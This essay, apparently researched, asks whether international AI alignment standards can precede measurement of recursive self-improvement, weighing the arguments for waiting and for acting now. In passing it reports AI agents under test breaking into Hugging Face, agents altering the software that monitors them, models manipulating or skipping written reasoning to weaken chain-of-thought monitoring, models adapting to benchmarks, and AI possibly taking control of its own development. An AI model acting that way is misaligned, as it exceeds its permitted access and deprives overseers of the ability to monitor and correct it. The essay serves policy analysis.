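# Whether international standards for AI alignment can be set before recursive self-improvement is measurable

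## The question and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to developing the next ones. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposes that the United States lead other countries in writing technical standards for the most advanced AI models, including standards for RSI. Two weeks earlier, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had called its efforts to measure its own progress toward RSI "still preliminary". No other company or institute has a measure that the rest accept. Can governments and companies set useful international standards for AI alignment before anyone can measure RSI?

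*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea behind RSI to 1965, when Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The idea remained theoretical for sixty years. Then, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. According to Mint, OpenAI said that RSI had not directly caused the breach but called the breach a preview of risks that could become much more severe. At the end of that month, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic, signed a statement on pacing the frontier, according to the South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?*.

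In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", and Anthropic claimed that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, under human supervision. By 28 September, a group of heads of state had issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance explained most of the gain.

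Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether a system tries to accomplish the task in front of it. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when its situation is unfamiliar or hostile. Value alignment is harder to check because a capable system may recognise any test as a test.

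RSI matters for alignment because it involves AI systems designing their successors. While people design each new model, they have a chance to notice problems in the last one before building the next. As AI systems take over the work, people have fewer such chances. OpenAI warned in September that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". How strict an alignment standard needs to be, and how soon it is needed, therefore depends partly on how far RSI has gone.

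### Two senses of one name

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and said no such system existed yet. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used the term for something much weaker, signs of AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, which Anthropic said it was already seeing. The Associated Press found a similar split among companies in a report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Some companies count any feedback from AI on improving a model, while others count only AI that works toward that goal fully autonomously.

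RSI in the weak sense is any AI contribution to the next model, while in the strong sense it is a loop that runs without people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, so RSI in the weak sense is plainly happening. RSI in the strong sense does not appear to be happening, since Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They report this in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND.

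Separating the two senses of recursive self-improvement (RSI) resolves much of the apparent disagreement. OpenAI wrote in September that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". A week later Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, answered the heads of state on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Companies can only limit the use of something they already use, so Brakel must mean something short of the closed loop. OpenAI's own usage also varies. It refers to "progress toward RSI" and to "full RSI", and the advertisement for its RSI team, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, describes systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct" research, which covers both senses.

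Kyunghyang Shinmun relayed the criticism that firms take advantage of the loose term by presenting ordinary coding automation as recursive self-improvement to interest investors. Some writers have begun to draw finer distinctions. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* summarises a September preprint (not yet peer-reviewed) that proposes five levels, from development that people mainly control to systems that improve their own process of improvement. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in his own name, separates "weak recursion" from "strong recursion". He would support laws that keep people in practical control of AI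 development, but he fears policies that "pathologize" the use of AI to improve AI, which he calls a longstanding practice in the field.

A standard based on the weak sense of recursive self-improvement would cover every AI company and, read literally, every engineer there who uses a coding assistant. One based on the strong sense would cover nobody today, and the first case it covered might be one that people could no longer stop. A usable standard probably has to use a definition between the two.

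From here on, "RSI" means the process as a whole, and "fully autonomous RSI" means the case in which humans play no part. "AI R&D automation" means the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do. RSI requires such automation, but a high share does not show that progress is speeding up. For example, if AI wrote all of a laboratory's code but a shortage of computing power still limited the pace of development, the next model would arrive no sooner.

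### Four kinds of standard

A technical standard is a published, agreed specification that is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Four kinds of standard are relevant here, and they serve quite different purposes.

A terminology standard fixes what words mean. Ingredient names on shampoo bottles, for example, follow a common list, so a person allergic to one preservative can look for the same word on every brand's label.

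A measurement standard fixes how to measure a quantity, so that people can compare results from different places. For example, laboratories determine the octane number shown on a petrol pump by running the fuel in a test engine of a specified design and comparing its tendency to knock with that of reference fuels.

A process standard sets out what an organisation must do and record, without setting a numerical result it must achieve. For example, the cleaning sheet on the door of a public toilet requires someone to clean at stated times and sign, but not to measure bacteria. ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, applies the same principle in more detail.

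A threshold standard requires an action once a measured quantity passes a stated value. Under the European standard for household carbon monoxide alarms, an alarm must sound within 3 minutes at 300 parts per million. At 50 parts per million, it must sound after 60 to 90 minutes.

OpenAI's proposal mixes different kinds of standards. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), it covers how to measure progress relevant to recursive self-improvement, which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review, and common severity levels for incidents.

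### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

OpenAI stressed that its standards "would not be licenses" and that national governments would decide whether to write them into law. Nearly all standards begin as voluntary. In an earlier post, OpenAI compared shared standards for AI laboratories to building codes and fire standards, which illustrate the most common way voluntary standards become mandatory. For example, the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes the US National Electrical Code, but electricians must follow it only where a state or city has adopted it into law.

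Government purchasing can have much the same effect without a rule that covers all sellers. US federal agencies have to buy software that people with disabilities can use. The rules for those purchases incorporate web accessibility guidelines from the World Wide Web Consortium, another private body, so firms that want the contracts follow the guidelines.

International trade law gives governments another reason to follow international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly finished, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. A rule that follows the standard and serves a legitimate aim, such as safety, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. More than 160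 members have accepted these terms. The agreement covers goods, though, and it is unclear how far it applies to an AI model offered as an online service.

The European Union links standards to law most deliberately. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a particular law, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this "harmonised standard" is then presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. It may prove compliance another way, but that usually costs more and carries more risk. The EU's AI Act relies on this system.

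The drafters of a voluntary standard do not control how it is later used. A government can give it legal force years later, even if it was premature. This is one reason even a voluntary standard on recursive self-improvement is worth arguing over.

### What "measurable" demands

A measurement needs a measurand, the exact quantity it is meant to determine. "How fast AI is improving itself" is not exact enough to be a measurand, but "the share of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026 that Claude wrote" comes close. Anthropic put that share at more than 80%.

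A measure must also be valid, meaning that it captures what people use it to judge. Code counts have poor validity. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because lines of code measure quantity over quality. OpenAI said more generally that such indicators are easy to gather but hard to interpret, since their relationship to research progress is uncertain.

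Repeatability means that the same team, applying the same procedure to the same thing, gets nearly the same answer twice. This can be hard to achieve when an AI model does the scoring. For example, Anthropic's figures on how often Claude succeeds at coding tasks come from another Claude acting as judge, so changing the judge could change the figure even if the work stayed the same.

The last requirement is that measurements be comparable between laboratories. Even mature measurements can easily fail this requirement. German petrol pumps display one kind of octane number and American pumps display the average of two, so a fuel sold as 95 in Germany would be labelled about 90 or 91 in the United States. Engineers know how to convert between these numbers, but no conversion exists for measurements of RSI, and outsiders often cannot repeat the original measurement at all. Salvaggio noted METR's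 report that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence behind its November estimate on the ground that it might help competitors.

The four kinds of standard need these things to very different degrees. A terminology standard needs none of them, only distinctions that people can apply consistently. A process standard needs very little, because an auditor can check that a company logged its experiments and that a named person reviewed them. But finding out whether the logging makes anyone safer would eventually take measurement.

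Measurement standards differ from other standards because agreeing on one is part of how a quantity becomes measurable. Engineers agreed on the octane scale around 1930, well before chemists could fully explain why fuels knock, but they had a test engine whose readings tracked the knock drivers could hear. If a committee fixes a procedure without tying it to something observable, every laboratory may end up reporting the same meaningless number.

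Threshold standards require the most evidence. The limits used in carbon monoxide alarms are based on a sound way to measure the gas and long study of how much of it harms a person over what time. A numerical threshold for RSI would likewise need a valid quantity to measure and grounds for thinking that danger begins near the chosen value. It is quite possible, then, that international standards can cover definitions and record-keeping before RSI is measurable, but cannot yet set numerical limits.

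### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people know what the technology does, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

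Both sides of the argument over recursive self-improvement draw on Collingridge's dilemma. Those who would wait for measurement rely on its first half, since a standard written in 2026 may address the wrong problem, and the routes described above could make it law. Those who would act now rely on the second half, since companies are already rebuilding their research around AI agents and will find it harder each year to work any other way. Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting. He advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct later, which for standards would mean short texts with early review dates.

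The two halves of the dilemma were decades apart for the car, but RSI could bring them much closer together. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that AI research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works so much faster than people. If he is right, enough evidence to satisfy cautious people might arrive at about the time it becomes hard to change course. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power may also limit progress. If these limits are strong, there is more time to measure RSI before setting standards, but nobody has yet measured their strength well.

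## The case for waiting until self-improvement can be measured

People who would wait for measurement can put their argument in four steps:

1. Whoever writes a standard has to specify what counts as complying with it.
2. For RSI, that requires a valid measure of RSI.
3. Nobody has one.
4. So any standard that people write now will be either empty, since every company could claim to meet it, or arbitrary, since nothing would justify its limits.

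These steps alone do not show that governments should wait, because an empty standard might be harmless and an arbitrary one might do more good than harm. The case for waiting also depends on the claim that a bad standard is worse than none. A bad standard could give false assurance, lock in a poor metric, favor the largest companies, and reduce work on the science of measurement.

### Waiting and doubting

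Some people oppose RSI standards because they doubt there will be anything to regulate. Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be* (June 2026) argued that people came up with all the important advances, such as reasoning models and tools for connecting models to other software. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, gave more technical reasons for doubt: models that train only on their own output tend to get worse, limited computing power may prevent runaway growth, and current systems lack the judgement to choose which problems are worth solving.

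If the doubters are right, standards for recursive self-improvement are unnecessary, and better measurement will confirm that. But Chen, Wang and Qu point out that none of these results limits how much AI can speed up human-directed research.

Someone can favour waiting and still expect recursive self-improvement very soon, as Dean Ball does, who distinguished weak from strong recursion in his newsletter. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), he predicted that AI agents would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands. He called this automation probably the most important development in AI over the coming year. A week later, he argued against imposing standards on it.

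### Which standards need a measure

Few people would dispute that a standard must specify what counts as compliance. The claim that this requires a valid measure of recursive self-improvement is weaker. For example, an auditor can check whether a company's accounts follow the accounting rules without measuring how good its managers are.

Only one of the four kinds of standard, the threshold standard, clearly needs a measure of recursive self-improvement first. It would be circular to require such a measure before anyone writes a measurement standard.

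*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) proposes a standard that researchers could use today in scientific papers on recursive self-improvement. Each claim would have to be matched to a particular test. For example, anyone who claims that a system improves itself repeatably should run the whole process at least twice from the start, and test the results on tasks that played no part in developing it. A journal editor could check this without knowing how fast AI is improving itself. The proposal covers published experiments, but not research that companies keep to themselves.

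Someone who favours waiting can reply that a company may follow every procedure and be no safer. That is true, but it concerns whether a standard works, while the original claim was that nobody could tell who complied.

### Whether anyone has a valid measure

Chen, Wang and Qu found almost nothing that a regulator could use. Of the 1,250 papers they collected, 60 dealt with theory, limits and safety, and the collection contained no method for showing that a training process is not improving itself past a threshold. They called such "governance-grade measurement" the field's "most underpopulated niche". *AutoDataBench* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents can write useful training data, repeats this finding and names two other surveys that list evaluation as an open problem.

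The figure of 60 is only a rough guide to how neglected the subject is. Chen, Wang and Qu worked from a sample, and the 379 papers they added to fill gaps came from searches on other topics. They also had no access to companies' unpublished work. But theory and safety were still the smallest group in their like-for-like comparison.

A valid test exists on a small scale. Suppose an AI system has changed its own method for making improvements. To find out whether the new method is better, Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a "swap test", in which the designers apply the old and new methods to the same starting system, with the same budget, and compare the results. Watching scores over time can mislead. In one of their examples, any method yields a gain of 0.1 from starting point A and 0.8 from starting point B. If the designers used the old method on A and the new one on B, the new one would look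 eight times as good, although the two are equal.

Researchers seldom run this test. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better method of improvement, only 4 compared the earlier and later methods from the same start with the same resources. Among 90 studies that described their own systems as RSI, 22% tested the results of two or more runs of the whole process. An AI assistant did most of the sorting behind that figure, and the share was 14% in a random sample that people checked.

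A leading AI company could run an equivalent test by giving last year's research agents and this year's the same starting model and the same computing power, then seeing which built the better successor. The test would take a great deal of computing power that the company would rather use for its next model.

METR's study of Anthropic, the nearest thing to an outside measurement at that scale, instead compared the company's progress with its own past. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It also warned that the benchmark index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, so the index may overstate the real gain.

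Earlier estimates had been lower. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post on METR's report, says that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5 times. These estimates may not all be of the same quantity, which is part of the problem. In Hyperdimensional, Ball also pointed out that METR had measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspected that people had very often specified them.

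It seems that measures of recursive self-improvement exist, but none that other people accept and can repeat. Secrecy is part of the reason. Sarma and colleagues found that the leading laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research they have automated, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check.

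One problem with waiting is that companies can influence how long it lasts if measurement depends on data that only they hold. Tobacco firms spent decades citing inconclusive studies to put off regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, invited METR in, but a policy of waiting would still reward a company that made itself hard to measure.

Governments that want evidence-based policy can help produce the evidence rather than wait for it. They can encourage tests before release, require companies to disclose more, and protect outside researchers from legal threats, then write rules based on what they learn.

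### Whether a standard would have to be empty or arbitrary

A minimum driving age of seventeen is a reasonable rule, even though the exact age is arbitrary, because people know that ten-year-olds should not drive and that most adults can. A numerical limit on recursive self-improvement would have no such basis. Nobody knows whether danger begins when AI doubles the speed of research or when it multiplies it by twenty, so a limit of five would be a guess. Critics of OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement make a similar complaint.

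The objection that early standards would be empty is less convincing. Business Today quoted OpenAI's hope that standards would create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". That phrase is empty on its own, since any company could call its evidence high-quality, but a standard could give it content by requiring repeated runs and comparisons from the same starting point, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng do. So the choice between empty and arbitrary standards applies mainly to numerical limits.

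### Ball's case against standards designed by officials

Ball made perhaps the strongest case for waiting in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026. He listed what the United States lacked, including safety standards for the most advanced models, cybersecurity rules for the laboratories that build them, and testing requirements for AI systems engineered by other AI systems. He still opposed imposing any of these, because he doubted that policymakers could design them well and thought that trying would probably make safety practices worse. He also expected advanced AI to change what standards could achieve and what people would want from them.

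That last point would matter even if officials were very able. If better AI will soon give auditors better tools and everyone a clearer view of the risks, a committee that waits a year may write a much better standard. Waiting makes most sense when knowledge is growing quickly and delay does little harm. Knowledge about RSI is probably growing quickly, but people disagree sharply about how much harm delay would do. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, agreed that premature standards could be ill-conceived, but warned that waiting for a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades.

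California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to document how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Ball did not want the public simply to trust the companies, and he noted that neither law includes a way to verify that they follow their own plans. He compared this to requiring Walmart to publish its income without having an auditor check the figure. Within 24 hours of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex that month, a group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53, and no trusted institution existed to settle the dispute.

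Ball's remedy was to have private organisations, under federal oversight, verify companies' claims about safety and security. They would also report to the government on the effects of automated AI research and help the industry write technical standards. This might not need a new law, because insurers could agree to cover only laboratories that pass. Ball disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to one organisation in this field and held a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

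Ball therefore wanted to postpone standards that officials design but let private bodies start work on others. In July he joined OpenAI to lead a team whose work includes RSI policy (Ball, 2026, *That Untravell'd World*). By November, he was writing in Hyperdimensional that there was good reason to require the largest companies to host outside evaluators, disclose worrying incidents and undergo safety audits. None of these requirements depends on measuring RSI.

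### Goodhart's law

Even if researchers find a valid measure of self-improvement, *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) gives reasons to think that it would not stay valid. The paper starts from Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 in work on monetary policy. Once people know which number they will be judged by, they try to improve that number, and it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. Volkswagen engineers, for instance, wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the company's diesel cars ran until the test was over.

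Gasser and colleagues think that AI makes this problem worse. Benchmarks directly influence what developers train a model to do, so a model can adapt to a test without any engineer working out how to beat it. Tests can also leak into training data by accident. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened with several standard benchmarks and GPT-4.

A measure of recursive self-improvement might look reliable in 2028 only because no rule yet depended on it, which counts against waiting as well as against early numerical limits. Companies usually want high scores, but a rule that restricted fast self-improvement would give them a reason to want low ones. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees told METR that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated such answers as very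 weak evidence. If a legal duty had applied once productivity rose tenfold, the same employees might have given lower answers.

Gasser and colleagues write about AI oversight in general, and they do not recommend waiting. They want "governing by learning", in which regulators would specify how people make decisions and what counts as evidence of harm instead of setting a target number. Regulators would use several measures and check them against one another, and each major evaluation framework would lapse unless someone showed that it still worked. Some bodies would mainly evaluate the evaluations. The US Food and Drug Administration already does something similar for medical devices that use AI. It asks in advance for a plan for how a device will change and how to validate the changes.

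The claim that metrics inevitably decay may be too strong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite studies of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs on which researchers competed for years, and of Kaggle, a site that runs data competitions. Those studies found that reusing the same test caused less distortion than the theoretical worst case.

### The harms of an early standard

A company that meets a standard may look safer than it is. Before NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in 1990, instruments indicated that its main mirror had the right shape. As Gasser and colleagues recount, those instruments were wrong, and the telescope's first images were blurred.

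Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate how easily an AI system's scores could create a similar illusion. Suppose a system tries 99 changes to itself, none of which helps, and keeps a change whenever its test score beats the best so far. If the scores vary independently by chance, the system will keep about four changes on average, and its score will rise by about two and a half standard deviations of the random variation. If the score measured safety, a regulator would mistake this rise for progress.

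A standard could guard against this by requiring a final test on fresh tasks, which would show no gain on average. And companies already publish reassuring figures without a shared standard.

A poor metric may be hard to replace once companies have built their reporting around it, as has happened in other industries. Automatic expiry dates would help. Karnofsky wants companies to adopt rough commitments, label them as preliminary and keep revising them, much as software is developed. This is easier for one company than for an international body. The International Organization for Standardization normally reviews its standards every five years, which is a long time in AI.

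Standards can also favour incumbents, because a large firm can spread the cost of lawyers, tests and paperwork over far more revenue than a start-up can. OpenAI, which is asking for RSI standards, is among the companies best able to afford them. In Hyperdimensional, Ball worried that even under his own proposal, verification might cost too much for new companies, and verifiers might become too lenient or join the industry in lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out. He also cited an estimate that audit fees average less than 0.10% of a public company's revenue, although he relied largely on an AI model's analysis for the figure. Even if it is right, an average for public companies is a poor guide to the burden on a start-up with hardly any revenue.

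Governments can exempt small developers, as California and New York do by limiting their laws to large ones. These exemptions protect most start-ups but do less for a company about to join the leaders. Waiting also benefits incumbents, because until a shared measure exists, the leading laboratories know far more than anyone else about how fast they are progressing, and they decide what to reveal.

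The remaining worry is that standards work would take time from the few people trying to measure RSI properly. There is so little research on the subject that a handful of specialists spending a year in committee meetings could slow it. But Chen, Wang and Qu suggest that the research is scarce partly because neither benchmarks nor companies' product plans reward it. A standard that required repeated runs and fair comparisons would give companies and journals a reason to support that work, though fixing a number early would discourage it.

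## The case for setting standards now

People who want standards now can accept that a poor standard does damage and still think delay would do more. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "no first step will be perfect" and that the greater risk was "waiting too long to take one."

### OpenAI's September proposal

Twelve days later, on 21 September, OpenAI published its proposal for international standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) lists the three problems OpenAI wanted the standards to solve: fragmented national rules, the difficulty of collective action, and uneven expertise.

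Risks are hard to compare when countries have different rules. Suppose one country records an incident every time an AI agent escapes a test environment, while another records only escapes that damage someone else's computers. Nobody could tell from the totals which country had the bigger problem. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI also thought such differences would make it harder to respond to threats that cross borders.

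Collective action is difficult because a company that stops to fix a safety problem loses ground to its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit. Each company may therefore keep going even if all of them would rather slow down together. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* later described the company's own experience of this. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards.

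Few governments employ people who can test a leading AI model. A shared standard would let other governments rely on methods developed elsewhere, much as countries with small drug regulators rely on the World Health Organization's list of medicines it has checked.

A voluntary standard would help more with fragmentation and expertise than with collective action. Common definitions and tests borrowed from others are useful even if some countries ignore them. But competitive pressure remains as long as a rival can ignore the standard without penalty. That pressure would ease only if companies could see that their rivals were complying, and if some customer, insurer or government penalised those that weren't.

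Constantin reported that OpenAI wanted standards for measuring both progress toward RSI and how much autonomous research happens inside an AI company. OpenAI also proposed immediate human review, and an obvious candidate for it is an AI agent changing the software that monitors it. The incident standards would cover which incidents companies should report and how to rate their severity. OpenAI also asked for secure channels through which governments and the operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other about vulnerabilities.

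The request for measurement standards hardly conflicts with the case for waiting, because it is a request to develop the missing measure. The review triggers and severity levels are more contentious, because whoever writes them now has to judge which research processes are dangerous without knowing how fast AI is improving itself.

OpenAI wanted the work to run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates the most advanced models, and through national industry bodies. They would build on the AI safety institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China is not on the list. Many of these institutes already work together in a network that CAISI launched in 2024 under an earlier name. OpenAI wanted the drafters to consult academics, independent experts, and developers of open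 and closed models, and to avoid favouring particular companies, countries or business models.

OpenAI ruled out "mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", as well as licences. It cited aviation as a field in which countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. Aviation does work that way, but national authorities must also certify each type of airliner before it carries passengers, which is the kind of approval OpenAI ruled out.

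OpenAI has asked for stricter rules within the United States. Lehane called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do. In June, OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that even under that law, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. OpenAI therefore seems to want governments to be able to require testing but not to block a model because of the results. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as writing that whether to proceed with fully autonomous RSI must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". It's hard to see how a democracy could choose not to proceed unless somebody had the power to stop developers.

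### Standards and a slower pace

Many of the people who asked for standards in 2026 also asked for slower development. These are different requests, because a company could meet a demanding standard without slowing down or slow down without following any standard.

In "An Alien Mind", published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he also wanted the leading companies' own safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

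Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, followed on 12 September with "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) relays a description of his plan as "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He also wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. The employees' July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", had a similar title. Lehane mainly asked for standards, but he wanted them to include shared rules on when development should slow or stop.

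The request for a slower pace appeals to some people who would otherwise wait for measurement. If RSI may advance faster than researchers can learn to measure it, slowing it would give them more time. Someone could therefore oppose setting a threshold today and still want laboratories to slow down until a good one is possible.

But limiting the rate of progress requires a measure of that rate, which is close to the measure of RSI that nobody has. A fixed-length delay avoids this problem. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided to delay the pretraining of new advanced models (the first and largest stage of their training) by six weeks. An outsider can count six weeks, but would find it harder to know when the company would otherwise have begun or how much other research it did in the meantime.

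### The companies' own interests

OpenAI would gain from some of the rules it proposes. The first of the three main goals in its September proposal was to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, while finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. OpenAI is therefore asking for standards on an activity it intends to pursue, and a standard it helped write might make that activity look acceptable. Lehane also described strong safeguards as part of what the United States needs for people to adopt AI widely, and wider adoption would bring OpenAI more customers.

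A company in the lead could also gain if everybody slowed down, because its rivals would have less chance to overtake it. OpenAI's June blueprint would replace state laws on the most serious AI risks with a single federal law. *Democratic governance of frontier AI*, a review of the blueprint by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes this as writing recent and pending state laws into federal law and then preventing the states from making their own. Companies would not have to follow many different laws, but states would be unable to act if Congress made the standards too weak or failed to update them.

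There is evidence on the other side. OpenAI gave something up by pausing, if its own account is right. Lehane wanted the requirements to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, so the burden would fall on OpenAI and its closest rivals rather than on start-ups. He also endorsed four California bills, including one on registering AI auditors and keeping them independent, and said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four. OpenAI said in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that it wanted to reduce risk without "locking today's industry structure into law". This stated aim is weak evidence, though, because hardly any company would say it wanted the opposite.

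Commercial interest can't explain all of the concern either. In September, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, wrote a paper about AI's risks with Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. Some opponents of a slowdown also have commercial interests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* names Jensen Huang among those resisting Amodei's proposal, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that laboratories use to train their models.

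A rule can be good even if the company asking for it stands to profit. In 1986, DuPont, then the largest maker of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans, announced its support for international limits on them. It could expect to make money from substitutes, but CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and the limits have helped it to recover. A company's self-interest is a poor reason to reject an AI standard outright, but it is a good reason to examine closely who chooses the tests, who carries them out and who sees the results.

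### Why the evidence may come too late

The general argument for acting early begins with irreversible harms. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), people can copy them, and the company cannot get the copies back. If AI systems ever took control of their own development, people might have no later chance to correct the mistake.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why irreversibility matters when people expect to learn more later. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but it cannot restore a valley it has flooded. So it's worth giving up some expected benefit to keep the choice open, even for a government that isn't averse to risk.

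People who would wait for measurement can use the same reasoning, because a bad standard may also be hard to undo. But a bad standard seems less permanent than the harm from setting standards too late, since committees do revise standards, if slowly, and legislatures amend laws. Like Collingridge's advice, the reasoning therefore supports early standards that are easy to change, and supports a fixed limit written into a treaty much less.

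Good evidence may not arrive before irreversible harm does, which strengthens the case for setting standards early. The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’* quotes Pachocki as expecting AI systems of the next few years to "increasingly drive their own development". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz paraphrases him as expecting recursive self-improvement within a few years, based on internal OpenAI results that outsiders can't check. Institutions usually move more slowly than that. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. If writing a standard takes years, waiting for clear evidence before starting means the standard will arrive years after the evidence.

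Some measurement of AI systems may be getting worse, which also weakens the case for waiting, since that case depends on measurement improving with time. Companies check for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Kahn explained that advanced models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manipulate what they write there and can complete some complex tasks without writing any reasoning. If this continues, a reviewer in 2028 may see less of an AI system's research work than a reviewer can today.

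Researchers may invent better tools before then. If they don't, standards that rely on human review will also become less useful. The decline in monitoring is therefore mostly a reason to set standards early if they would slow or reverse it, for example by requiring companies to show that they can monitor a model before they give it more freedom. Lehane called monitoring the most urgent place to start.

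Governments agreed to limit CFCs before the evidence was complete. When they signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but had not firmly established that CFCs caused it. Strong evidence arrived within months, and governments tightened the limits in 1990. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, further delay would have prolonged the damage long after everyone agreed on the cause.

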